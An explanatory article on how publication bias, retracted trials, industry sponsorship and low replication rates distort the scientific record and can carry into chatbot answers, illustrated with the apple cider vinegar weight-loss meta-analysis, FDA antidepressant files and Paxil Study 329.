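# How publication bias and retracted findings in scientific papers affect what AI models recommend

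## How research papers reach a model's answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about medicine and science by drawing on published research, either directly or through news stories and web pages that repeat it. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, and papers go on circulating after a retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on them. These well-known faults can carry over into what a chatbot recommends. In a survey of February and March 2026 by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 13% of the public had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool to get advice about it. They made up 41% of those who use AI for health information, so roughly a third of the public uses AI for that purpose.

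### An example: vinegar and weight loss

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether apple cider vinegar helps people lose weight. Recent research seems to settle the question. *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 19 September 2025) pooled ten trials and reported an average loss of about 7.4 kg, or 9.4% of body weight. The abstract describes vinegar as a potentially "promising and accessible" aid to short-term weight management.

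Four days later a journal retracted one of the ten trials. The trial had reported that overweight teenagers and young adults in Lebanon lost 6 to 8 kg in 12 weeks of drinking vinegar. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, had asked statisticians to repeat the analysis. They could not reproduce the results and found irregularities in the data. Eric Trexler, one of the scientists who had criticised the trial, told Michigan Public's *How apple cider vinegar cured everything — until it didn't* (2025) that the reported weight loss, which rivalled that from drugs such as Ozempic, had looked implausible from the start.

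The rest of the evidence has problems too. *Vinegar Intake Reduces Body Weight, Body Fat Mass, and Serum Triglyceride Levels* (Kondo, Kishi and colleagues, 2009) reported another of the ten trials. All five authors worked at the research institute of Mizkan, a vinegar maker with an interest in the result, though that does not make the result wrong. Other trials may have gone unpublished. Castagna and colleagues drew funnel plots, which chart each trial's result against its precision and become lopsided when small trials with disappointing results are missing. Their plots were lopsided, notably so for body mass index, and the team warned of possible publication bias, the tendency of studies to be published or not according to their results. The warning is in the discussion section, so a person or chatbot that reads only the abstract will miss it.

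*Vinegar Consumption and Health*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, put the weight loss at about 1 kg. Its 12 trials include the Mizkan trial but not the retracted one. Its statistical test found no significant publication bias, but such tests easily miss bias with only a dozen trials. The retraction probably explains only part of the gap between 1 kg and 7.4 kg. The larger figure was converted from a pooled effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which equals 7.4 kg only if the standard deviation of body weight was about 19 kg. A chatbot could therefore cite a peer-reviewed source for either number.

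### From trial to guideline

This example involves different kinds of documents, and a finding changes as it moves between them. A journal article is a report that a journal has accepted, usually after peer review, in which other researchers criticise the manuscript. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online without waiting for that review. Peer review is a fairly weak guarantee. The Lebanese trial passed it even though the publisher's own policy required trials to be registered in advance and nobody had registered this one. Registration means entering a trial in a public register before it starts, so that a record of it exists even if no results appear.

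A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so any other differences between the groups are accidental, and some are to be expected. Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025) reports that James Heathers, a research integrity consultant, became suspicious of a trial of apple cider vinegar for weight loss partly because its groups were almost identical in age, height and weight.

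A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a stated method, and often pools the numbers in a meta-analysis. Castagna and colleagues screened 2,961 records to find their ten trials. Clinical guidelines, the next step, are "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", which draw on systematic reviews and weigh benefits against harms, according to the definition adopted in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

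Each step makes the finding shorter and more authoritative, and moves the reader further from the original data. An error can persist through every step. Xu and colleagues examined 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. The retracted trials had substantially distorted a conclusion in 68 of the reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those 68 reviews.

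Findings also spread outside scholarly papers. BMJ Group promoted the vinegar trial with a press release, and news media around the world covered it. Other papers had cited it only three times by the day of its retraction, according to Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Most text repeating the trial's claim is therefore probably journalism and web content, which a retraction notice on the journal's site doesn't correct.

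### How training turns text into weights

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, called a training corpus. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments store grammar, facts and habits of phrasing in the weights. They do not store papers as separate documents, so a model that recalls a claim about vinegar has no attached record of which paper the claim came from.

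Truth plays no direct part in this. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the statements in the corpus carry no true or false labels, and the model learns to approximate the overall distribution of the text. A small calculation shows what that means for a skewed literature. The usual penalty in training is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that nine in ten passages about a type of trial go on to report a benefit, and the model gives that continuation probability *p*. The average penalty is then

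−0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest at *p* = 0.9. Training pushes the model towards the proportions in its corpus, whatever the proportions in the world. OpenAI's post summarises a research paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, which argues that models would make errors even if they learned from flawless text, and that one may expect higher error rates from realistic text with errors in it.

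This first stage is called pretraining. In the second, post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant with particular standards of behaviour, which can make it more cautious or more agreeable than its pretraining data alone would. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, describes both stages for its recent models but identifies the training data only in broad categories, such as public information from the internet and synthetic data from other models.

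Developers of open models give more detail about their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the corpus of one such model, from the Allen Institute for AI. Web pages supply 76.1% of its 5.9 trillion tokens, and 83.8 million academic PDFs supply 13.6%. The institute's crawler collected 238 million PDFs from academic sites and repositories, without bypassing paywalls. Filters then removed documents not in English, spam, near-duplicates, sensitive personal information, and files that consisted largely of tables or numbers. The report describes no step that checks whether a journal has retracted a paper.

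### Training cutoffs

The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, it is June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates can differ, as they do for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model that Anthropic still listed that September. Its reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. The vinegar trial was published before both dates and retracted after them, so the weights of Haiku 4.5 may well reflect the trial and its headlines but cannot reflect the retraction notice.

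A single cutoff date can mislead, because different parts of a corpus end at different times. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its dedicated copy of Wikipedia stops at March 2023. Retractions are also slow, with a median of 21.3 months from publication to retraction among the trials that Xu and colleagues studied. Any corpus, including a newer model's, will therefore contain recent trials that journals have yet to retract.

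### Recall and retrieval

A model that answers from its weights alone relies on recall. Anthropic tests this by asking a model factual questions "without letting it look anything up online". With retrieval, software turns the question into a search, fetches documents, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model then composes an answer from that text and its weights. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so a retraction notice found in one conversation doesn't affect the next person's answer unless a search finds it again.

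Retrieval can help a model find information published after its training cutoff. Whether it helps with a retracted paper depends on whether the model finds the journal's own page with its retraction notice, an unmarked copy in a repository, or a news story from the week of publication. Thelwall (2026) concluded in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* that models have little ability to tell retracted papers from valid ones unless they check online. Models may fail to mention even old retractions. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, described ChatGPT recommending a food study without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

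### Inheriting, amplifying and correcting

A model's answers are not necessarily as faulty as the literature they draw on. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies of a family of treatments and 500 have positive results. Journals publish 450 of the positive studies and only 50 of the others. The published literature is then 90% positive, although only 50% of all the studies were positive.

Studies of these treatments succeed 50% of the time, but the literature implies a rate of 90%. A model whose answers also convey 90% repeats the literature's error of 40 percentage points. A model that conveys 98% increases the error to 48 points, while one that conveys 65% corrects most of it but is still 15 points too high.

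A model could plausibly inherit, amplify or correct the bias in published research. The calculation about next-word prediction suggests that inheritance is the default. Amplification could occur if a chatbot always gives the likeliest answer, because when nine in ten papers report a positive result, it would report one every time. Correction is possible because the training text also includes criticism of published research, including reports that many findings fail when other scientists repeat the study, and because retrieval can bring in a trial register or a retraction notice. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit the literature's positive skew, but presents this as a hypothesis and proposes an experiment to test it.

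Measuring any of this requires an estimate of the truth. The invented example gives the true figure, but real estimates are rougher. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. The second figure is closer to what unfiltered research would show, but researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for that format, so it doesn't show exactly what the standard papers left out. The direction of a model's error also matters. In the invented example, a model that conveyed 20% would be closer to the truth than the literature is, but it would steer people away from treatments that work.

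### Missing, slanted and withdrawn studies

The vinegar evidence shows three kinds of error that call for different remedies. Missing studies are the hardest to address by examining individual papers, because a model cannot read a trial that nobody wrote up. Every published trial on the question might be honest and competent while the collection as a whole misleads. Information from outside the published literature can help, such as a register that lists trials without results. So can lowering confidence across fields where positive results are suspiciously common.

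A published study can be slanted by how its authors designed it, which results they chose to report, or how they worded the conclusions. In a well-known example, Study 329 tested the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers, and its 2001 report described the drug as safe and effective. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached a formal warning only after more than 20 years of criticism, and it has not retracted the paper. For studies like this, a model would need to give more weight to the data than to the abstract and consider who funded the research.

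Software can look up the public label that marks a paper as retracted, but the reviews, guidelines and news stories that repeat the paper's claim carry no label of their own. Retractions also come late. Critics set out the flaws in the vinegar trial in May 2024, about 16 months before it was retracted. Checking for retractions would also do little about commercial slant, since industry had funded only 34 of the 1,330 retracted trials that Xu and colleagues examined.

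## How selective publication distorts the scientific record

Much selective publication depends on statistical significance. Researchers usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the treatment did nothing, and call the result significant if that probability is below 5%. Many null results, which don't reach significance, are never published. A null result doesn't show that the treatment is useless, because a small study can easily miss a modest benefit.

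*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) plots more than a million z-values that other researchers had extracted from biomedical papers published between 1976 and 2019. A z-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between studies. A result is statistically significant if its z-value is beyond about 2 in either direction. Values between −2 and 2 were strikingly scarce. Most of the results came from abstracts, so this scarcity reflects null results that researchers left out of their abstracts as well as unpublished studies. Van Zwet and Cator also collected 732 results from an early step of analysis, before researchers had chosen what to emphasise, and found that small values were the most common.

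Selective reporting also happens within published studies. A trial may measure pain, mobility, sleep, mood and days off work. If the treatment does nothing and the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5%. Readers of an article that presents only the significant outcome can't see this risk unless they can compare the article with a plan that named the main outcome in advance.

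Flexible analysis works in much the same way. Researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, how to handle people who drop out and what other factors to adjust for, and several choices may be defensible. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, measured how much such choices matter in the social sciences by having at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data behind each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, and 57% did so within a margin four times as wide. The conclusions held up better, as 74% agreed with the original, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% pointed the opposite way. A researcher who wants a positive result can therefore often find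 one without inventing data.

### What share of positive findings is true

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. They detect 50 of the true effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5% reach significance by chance, which makes 45 false positives.

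| | Positive result | Null result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Hypothesis false | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

So 50 of the 95 positive findings are true, or about 53%. The 5% threshold is the chance that a false hypothesis will produce a positive finding, and this field tests nine false hypotheses for every true one. People often expect 95% of positive findings to be true because they misread the threshold as the chance that a positive finding is wrong.

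Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula. Let *R* be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, 1 − β the power, and α the significance threshold. The share of positive findings that are true is then

(1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α).

In a response, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, Pauker (2005) pointed out that the formula is simpler in odds. The odds that a positive finding is true equal *R* times the power divided by the threshold. In the example, *R* is 1/9 and the power is ten times the threshold, so the odds are 10 to 9, which is the same 53%. If the power were only 20%, the odds would be 4 to 9, and 31% of positive findings would be true. If half of the hypotheses tested were true, 91% of positive findings would be true at 50% power.

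Ioannidis also added a term for bias, *u*, the proportion of would-be null results that are reported as positive because of flexible analysis or selective reporting. If *u* is 10%, the example gains 5 true positives and about 86 false ones. The share of positive results that are true falls from 53% to 30%, so a fairly small amount of bias lowers it more than a large loss of power does.

Whether most published findings are false depends on the numbers put into the formula, and nobody can observe *R* directly. Ioannidis estimated that about 85% of findings are true for well-conducted randomised trials of treatments with an even chance of working, about 25% for small early trials, and far fewer for searches through thousands of genes. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect.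 But they called the proof partly circular, because under the model even a meta-analysis can provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that the equations work with any significance threshold, and that even without bias, probably less than half of findings are true in most research other than large studies and randomised trials.

A more basic limitation, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes, is that the framework treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. Real treatments have effects of different sizes, and a drug that lowers blood pressure by an amount too small to be useful would still count as working. The formula is best used to understand what makes positive findings unreliable. The 53% describes an invented field, and there is no reason to apply it to medicine as a whole.

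### When hiding null results does harm

In the example, 50 of the 95 positive findings are true whether journals publish all 1,000 studies or reject all 905 null results, so the missing null results aren't what lowers the true share to 53%. Hiding a null result about one hypothesis doesn't affect whether a positive result about a different hypothesis is correct.

Other teams may waste money retesting the 905 ideas whose results went unpublished. The field's success rate also appears to be 100% when it is 9.5%, and a language model could repeat that error.

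The direct harm to a claim comes when several studies test the same hypothesis and only some of them appear. Suppose five teams independently test each of the 1,000 hypotheses. At least one team gets a positive result for about 97 of the 100 true hypotheses, and for about 204 of the 900 false ones. Ioannidis's formula for *n* teams covers this case:

*R*(1 − βⁿ) / (*R* + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − *R*βⁿ).

With five teams, it gives 32%. The loss is larger for a claim with a mixed record. If exactly one of the five tests was positive, a reader who sees all five should put the chance that the hypothesis is true at about 8%. A reader who sees only the positive study and assumes it was the only test would put that chance at 53%.

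*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens as such studies accumulate. Readers in the model update their beliefs correctly after every published study, but don't realise that some studies are missing. With 60% power and a 5% threshold, each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.05, or 12. Each negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so it takes nearly three negatives to cancel one positive. Tests of a false claim produce 19 negatives for every positive, and readers who see them all will soon reject the claim. But if only one negative in ten is published, readers see about two for every positive, and further research makes them more confident in the false claim.

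In the simulations with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim was likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. When too few negative results are published, demanding more evidence doesn't help much, because the additional evidence is skewed too. Flexible analysis makes the problem worse by raising the false-positive rate. If the real rate is 25% while readers assume 5%, some false claims can become accepted even when every negative result is published. True claims were rarely rejected in the model.

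Once a claim is widely believed, a negative result becomes newsworthy and journals may be more willing to print it, which partly protects the scientific record. Nissen and colleagues found that this sharply reduced the acceptance of false claims in many of their scenarios. They cite research on whether animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative findings became more common later. If a topic follows this pattern, a model whose training data ends soon after research on it begins would learn from the years when published results were most one-sided.

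*Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (De Winter and Happee, 2013) used a simulation to argue that selective publication can produce an accurate estimate from fewer published papers. In the simulation, a study is published only if its result differs significantly from the average of earlier published studies, so later papers tend to correct an exaggerated first result. *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing* (Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues, 2014) reran the simulation and pointed out that 40 published papers required an average of 704 completed studies. When the true effect was zero, scientists needed about 114 studies to establish that it was negligible, compared with about four if they published everything. The scheme is also unrealistic, since journals mostly favour results that differ from zero, whatever earlier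 studies found.

### Why significant effects look too large

Selecting results for statistical significance also exaggerates effects, including real ones. For example, a pill might truly reduce weight by 1.96 kg and be tested in many small trials, each with a standard error of 1 kg. A trial is significant only if its estimate is at least 1.96 kg, which happens by chance in half of the trials (50% power). The estimates form a bell curve around the true value, and those in the upper half are on average 0.8 standard errors above it. The significant trials therefore show an average loss of about 2.76 kg, 1.4 times the true loss, without any error or dishonesty by the researchers.

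Van Zwet and Cator proved that this exaggeration grows as power falls. With low power, only an estimate that happens to land far from the true effect can reach significance. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an extreme case, which the statisticians Gelman and Carlin simulated in 2014. In a study with 6% power, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign, which would make a harmful treatment look helpful or a helpful one look harmful.

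Low power is common in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated the power of 23,747 randomised trials to detect the effects that the treatments actually had. The trials came from the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews, and their median power was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Power is often this low even though researchers usually aim for 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit that doctors would care about, because many treatments turn out to do less than people hoped. The 2.9 figure isn't the right correction for every significant trial, since trials with high power produce more than their share of significant results. For a trial that only just reached significance, the typical exaggeration was a factor of about 1.7.

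A reader with access to every trial could average the results, and the low estimates would balance the high ones. Averaging only the statistically significant trials gives an estimate that looks precise but is still too high. Statistical methods can shrink inflated estimates towards zero, but abstracts normally give the unadjusted number, which is the one a chatbot is most likely to repeat.

Inflated estimates can also make the next study too small. The guide gives the example of a researcher who sees a hazard ratio of 0.65 in an early trial, meaning that events such as deaths occur at a rate 35% lower with the treatment. A confirmatory trial of 500 patients then seems large enough. If the true ratio is 0.92, that trial is far too small and will probably miss the effect. People may then conclude that the drug has failed, when the problem was the original estimate.

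### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

Drug regulators hold one of the few records from which selective publication can be measured. Companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trial they intend to use to support a new drug, state in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these FDA files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. A 2022 update (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Effect sizes here are the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations.

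| | Older drugs (2008 study) | Newer drugs (2022 update) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| – unpublished | 1 | 0 |
| Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| – published as such | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

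For the older drugs, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs did beat placebo on average, but the published effect was 32% larger than the effect in the FDA's files. A model that learned about these drugs only from the journal articles, and repeated their claims, would overstate both how often the trials were positive and how well the drugs worked.

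By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journals reported the remaining trials seems to account for most of the further rise to 0.41. In the 11 articles that presented an unfavourable trial as favourable, the planned main outcome was not significant. Nine left it out and two gave more prominence to a positive result. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

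The newer trials show a real improvement, though it is hard to say how large. The gap in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That comparison is lenient because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials. Journals published all the trials of the two newest drugs, with results that matched the FDA's.

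Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, show how flexible analysis can work. Neither trial was positive on its planned analysis. Their results appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was significant, and the abstract highlighted it. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10 and not significant. Anyone relying on the article alone had to reach the fifth page of its results section to learn that the individual trials had failed.

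Laws now require many trials to post their results in public registers, whether or not a journal accepts them, but compliance is uneven. In France, 21% of public-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a register within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector trials, according to *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (Prescrire, 2026). *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study in which half of all European medicine trials violated a new transparency law. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026). *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that even for studies linked to newly approved drugs, results took longer on average to appear than the legal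 limit of one year.

These figures measure missing or late results, which is not quite the same as publication bias. A hospital that reports none of its trials withholds evidence without favouring positive findings. Still, a chatbot that checks a register can't determine whether an unreported trial succeeded or failed.

### How often findings replicate

Where no regulator keeps a file of studies, researchers can check published findings by repeating the studies. The largest such effort in the social sciences is part of SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers drew papers at random from well-known journals, but cost and the availability of suitable researchers limited which ones they could replicate.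 Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and the teams used the original materials where they could. Some teams collected new data, while others used existing data that the original study had not used.

All 274 claims were positive results. Replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 151 of them (55.1%). Some papers supplied several claims, and weighting each paper equally lowers the figure to 49.3%. With that weighting, about 40% of replications found no significant effect and 10% found a significant effect with a different pattern from the original.

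"About half" is a fair summary of the replication rate, but the rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original study with the replication and testing whether the combined result was significant. This counts the original result as evidence for its own replication, so it makes sense only if selection hadn't inflated the original. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. This is a demanding test, which a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect.

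The median correlation also shrank, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for about 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. Few other results were available, since 89.6% of all the claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant.

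Earlier projects found similar problems. According to The New York Times (2026), psychologists repeated 100 studies in the early 2010s and matched the original results 39% of the time, and fewer than half of the results held up when another team repeated 50 cancer biology experiments on animals and human cells. SCORE's higher rate doesn't show that science has improved since then, because the projects covered different fields and sampled papers differently. None of them measured how often trials of medical treatments replicate, so a chatbot shouldn't discount every drug trial by half based on these results.

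### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is evidence against a claim, but it can also be a false negative. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6%, assuming that the true effect is as large as the original study reported. If the original study overstated the effect, the real power is lower. The median replication had 545 participants. By a rough calculation, a study of that size has about a 35% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.10.

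The earlier formula shows how far one failed replication should change someone's mind. A positive finding from the invented field has a 53% chance of being true. If a replication with 65% power fails, that chance drops to 29%. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 94%. A failure would be close to decisive only if the power were very high. At 99% power, it would reduce the chance to about 1%.

The two studies may also have tested slightly different things. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on American politics that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory of why the effect occurred. An effect might also be real in one population and absent in another, or the new team might make a mistake.

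A successful replication does not prove a claim either. If the original study used a faulty questionnaire or overlooked another cause of the result, a replication that copies its design can repeat the error. Tyner and colleagues consider overconfidence in published claims a bigger problem than the failed replications themselves. A chatbot therefore gives a better answer by saying "one study found this, and a larger one did not" than by declaring the claim established or debunked.

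## How industry funding and favourable wording shape clinical trials

Companies help fund most highly cited clinical trials. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials published since 2019 and found that 409 (68%) had some industry funding. In 364 of the 409 (89%), the abstract's conclusion favoured the company's product. The figure was 92% when companies paid for the whole trial and 80% when they shared the cost with other funders.

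These numbers alone don't prove bias. Researchers tend to cite trials of drugs that work, and Siena and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable even if the drug merely proved no worse than a rival or helped only a subgroup of patients. But comparisons with independently funded research also suggest bias. The tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company's product is called sponsorship bias, and it can arise without false data.

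### Choices that favour the sponsor

A drug's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. Suppose pain falls by 20 points on a 100-point scale with either a new drug or the standard painkiller, and by 12 with a placebo. A trial against placebo will show an 8-point benefit for the new drug, while a trial against the standard painkiller will show none. Both results are correct, but a doctor deciding whether to switch patients needs the comparison with the standard painkiller. In *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) examined 1,532 randomised trials from three leading medical journals. Company-funded trials were more likely than other trials to use a placebo, and the team notes that companies often have little incentive to test their drug against an existing one.

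If a trial does include a rival drug, the sponsor can influence the result by choosing the rival's dose. Too low a dose makes the rival look ineffective, and too high a dose causes more side effects, which makes the sponsor's drug look gentler.

Sponsors also choose what to measure. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as blood sugar or tumour size, used in place of something patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack or living longer. Surrogates are quicker to measure, but a drug can improve one without helping the patient. Hughes and colleagues found surrogate outcomes more often in company-funded trials.

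A trial can be designed so that a drug passes easily. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points and enough patients, a drug that cures 77% of people can pass against one that cures 80%. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of economic studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every company-funded study concluded that the company's own statin was good value, even compared with competing statins. Competing statins can't all be the best value, but each manufacturer may be able to find a comparison or a group of patients that favours its product.

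After a trial ends, the company that funded it may decide which results to release. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu after trials funded by its maker, Roche, suggested that it reduced hospital admissions and serious complications. According to Hughes and colleagues, a later review found that 60% of the patient data from the large treatment trials had never been published. The drug looked less effective when those data were included.

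Companies often help with the analysis too. Their employees analysed data in 47% of the 600 highly cited trials and were the only analysts in 21%. Yet only 4.5% had a first author who worked in industry, so the first name on a paper is a poor guide to who did the work. Outsiders could already obtain the data for 16 of the 600 trials, and for just one of the 303 that companies funded alone.

### How much difference funding makes

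Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on medical research, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The main synthesis is a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which used 75 of these studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. The review found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of company-funded ones would.

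Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company-funded studies were done badly. Reviewers usually rate a trial's risk of bias with a checklist of items such as whether the trial assigned patients properly at random and how many dropped out. Company-funded studies did about as well as others on most items and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard risk-of-bias ratings can't explain the difference in results.

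This makes sense because the checklists assess whether a trial gave a fair answer to its own question. A well-run trial against placebo can score highly even if a comparison with an existing drug would have been more useful. Rating a published trial also can't reveal that the company left another one unpublished. A chatbot that judged studies only by such a checklist could therefore miss much of the bias.

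Industry funding can be linked to favourable results in reviews as well as trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 without such funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the ratings barely distinguished the groups. The size of the difference in results is very uncertain because the industry funded only four of the reviews.

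The Cochrane figures don't show how much of the gap comes from companies testing better drugs. To address this, Tamar Oostrom, a health economist at Ohio State University, compared double-blind trials from 1979 to 2015 that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics in adults but had different funders. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved than in trials with the same comparators and no such involvement. An effect of 0.30 standard deviations in independent trials would become about 0.45 with that involvement.

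Selective publication appears to be the main cause of that gap, since most of it disappeared when Oostrom included unpublished trials. The quality of the drug can't explain the gap, because the drug is the same, and she found little evidence that trial design or the choice of patients was responsible. A small part of the gap remained unexplained, and she couldn't rule out that some companies had manipulated results.

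Her finding may not apply to other areas of medicine, because few other conditions have so many similar trials with different funders. But for these psychiatric drugs, it suggests that tracking down the missing trials would remove more of the bias than reading published papers more critically.

### Study 329

Study 329, the trial of paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers, combined several of these problems. Its sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective* (2015) reports that the trial randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. The results published in 2001 covered eight weeks of treatment, according to Psychiatric News (2015).

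The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell below 8 or dropped by at least half. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either outcome. Two critics, Jureidini and Tonkin, pointed this out in a 2003 letter to the journal, which 1boringoldman quotes in *the lesson of Study 329*.

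*You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026) quotes GSK's own summary of the paroxetine trial as saying that support for the drug came "mainly from the secondary measures", four of which reached significance. The abstract of the 2001 paper nevertheless concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

The paper had 22 named authors, but documents released in a lawsuit suggest that someone else wrote it. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft from a summary of the company's report, with limited input from the named authors. Her credit, in small print, was for "editorial assistance". The authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten. The company sent copies to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, although the FDA had never approved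 the drug for that age group.

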